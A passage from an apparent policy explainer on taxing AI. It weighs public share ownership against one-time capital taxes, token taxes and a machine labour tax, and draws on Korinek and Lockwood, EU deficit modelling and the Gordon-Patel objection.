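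Korinek and Lockwood see publicly owned shares as insurance. If AI makes wages shrink, the shares are likely to be worth a lot, and if AI disappoints, the government still has its wage taxes. They are more cautious about one-time taxes on capital, which don't harm investment if nobody expects them and everybody believes they will never be repeated. Sanders has announced his, so investors can expect it, and an investor who has lost half of a company once may reasonably fear a second tax. A fund could provide the same insurance without a compulsory transfer by buying shares with money from other taxes.

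In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend argue that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Dynan and colleagues say that owning shares might work better than taxing profits at a higher rate. A new Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares, and companies have many ways to reduce their taxable profits but want to reward their shareholders. But the government would have to decide which firms count as AI companies, whether to vote its shares, and whether to buy into companies before they are listed. A fund with votes in OpenAI might also face pressure to use them for political ends.

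### The case for a machine labour tax

If the only goal is revenue, most of the alternatives are better than a low tax on AI sales. The better arguments for taxing machine work concern who owns the AI, when the revenue arrives and which technologies firms choose to develop.

Europe has the strongest revenue case for a machine tax because of foreign ownership of the new capital. In the EU model, the 2.9-point rise in the deficit shrinks to 0.8 points if governments tax that capital where firms use it instead of where its owners live, and to 0.2 if public services don't grow. A tax on AI use would work in a similar way, since it would raise revenue when a German insurer uses an American model, even if the profits go to California. A higher German corporate tax rate would not reach most of those profits, and a tax on consumers' chatbots, which Korinek and Lockwood accept, would not apply to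 the insurer. But the model gives no estimate of how much a token tax would recover, and American tariffs could cost Europe more than the tax raised.

A tax on sales also raises revenue before AI companies make a profit. Casar adds in the TaxProf Blog interview that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, so they may not rise when AI puts people out of work.

Korinek and Lockwood, who are generally critical of robot taxes, mention another argument that Korinek developed with Joseph Stiglitz. When compensating workers afterwards is costly, a tax on machines that replace people can lead inventors to work on machines that help people instead. A robot maker who expects the tax has more reason to build a tool that helps an assembler work faster instead of one that does the assembler's job. The argument weakens as AI improves, since steering inventors achieves little once machines can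 do nearly everything better than people. It supports a tax that is introduced early and distinguishes replacing workers from helping them, which a token tax doesn't do.

Gordon and Patel object that no AI tax can both slow AI and raise much money, because the more use it deters, the less there is to tax. This is a serious problem for a token tax, but less of one for a charge that matches the tax on a wage, since the government collects about the same whether the firm uses workers or machines. If machines could take over 1.6 million American jobs, about 1% of the total, each paying $50,000 a year, the government would collect roughly $18 billion a year whether people or machines did the work. That is six times what a 3% tax on AI would raise now, but the government would need a reliable way to measure the machines' work.
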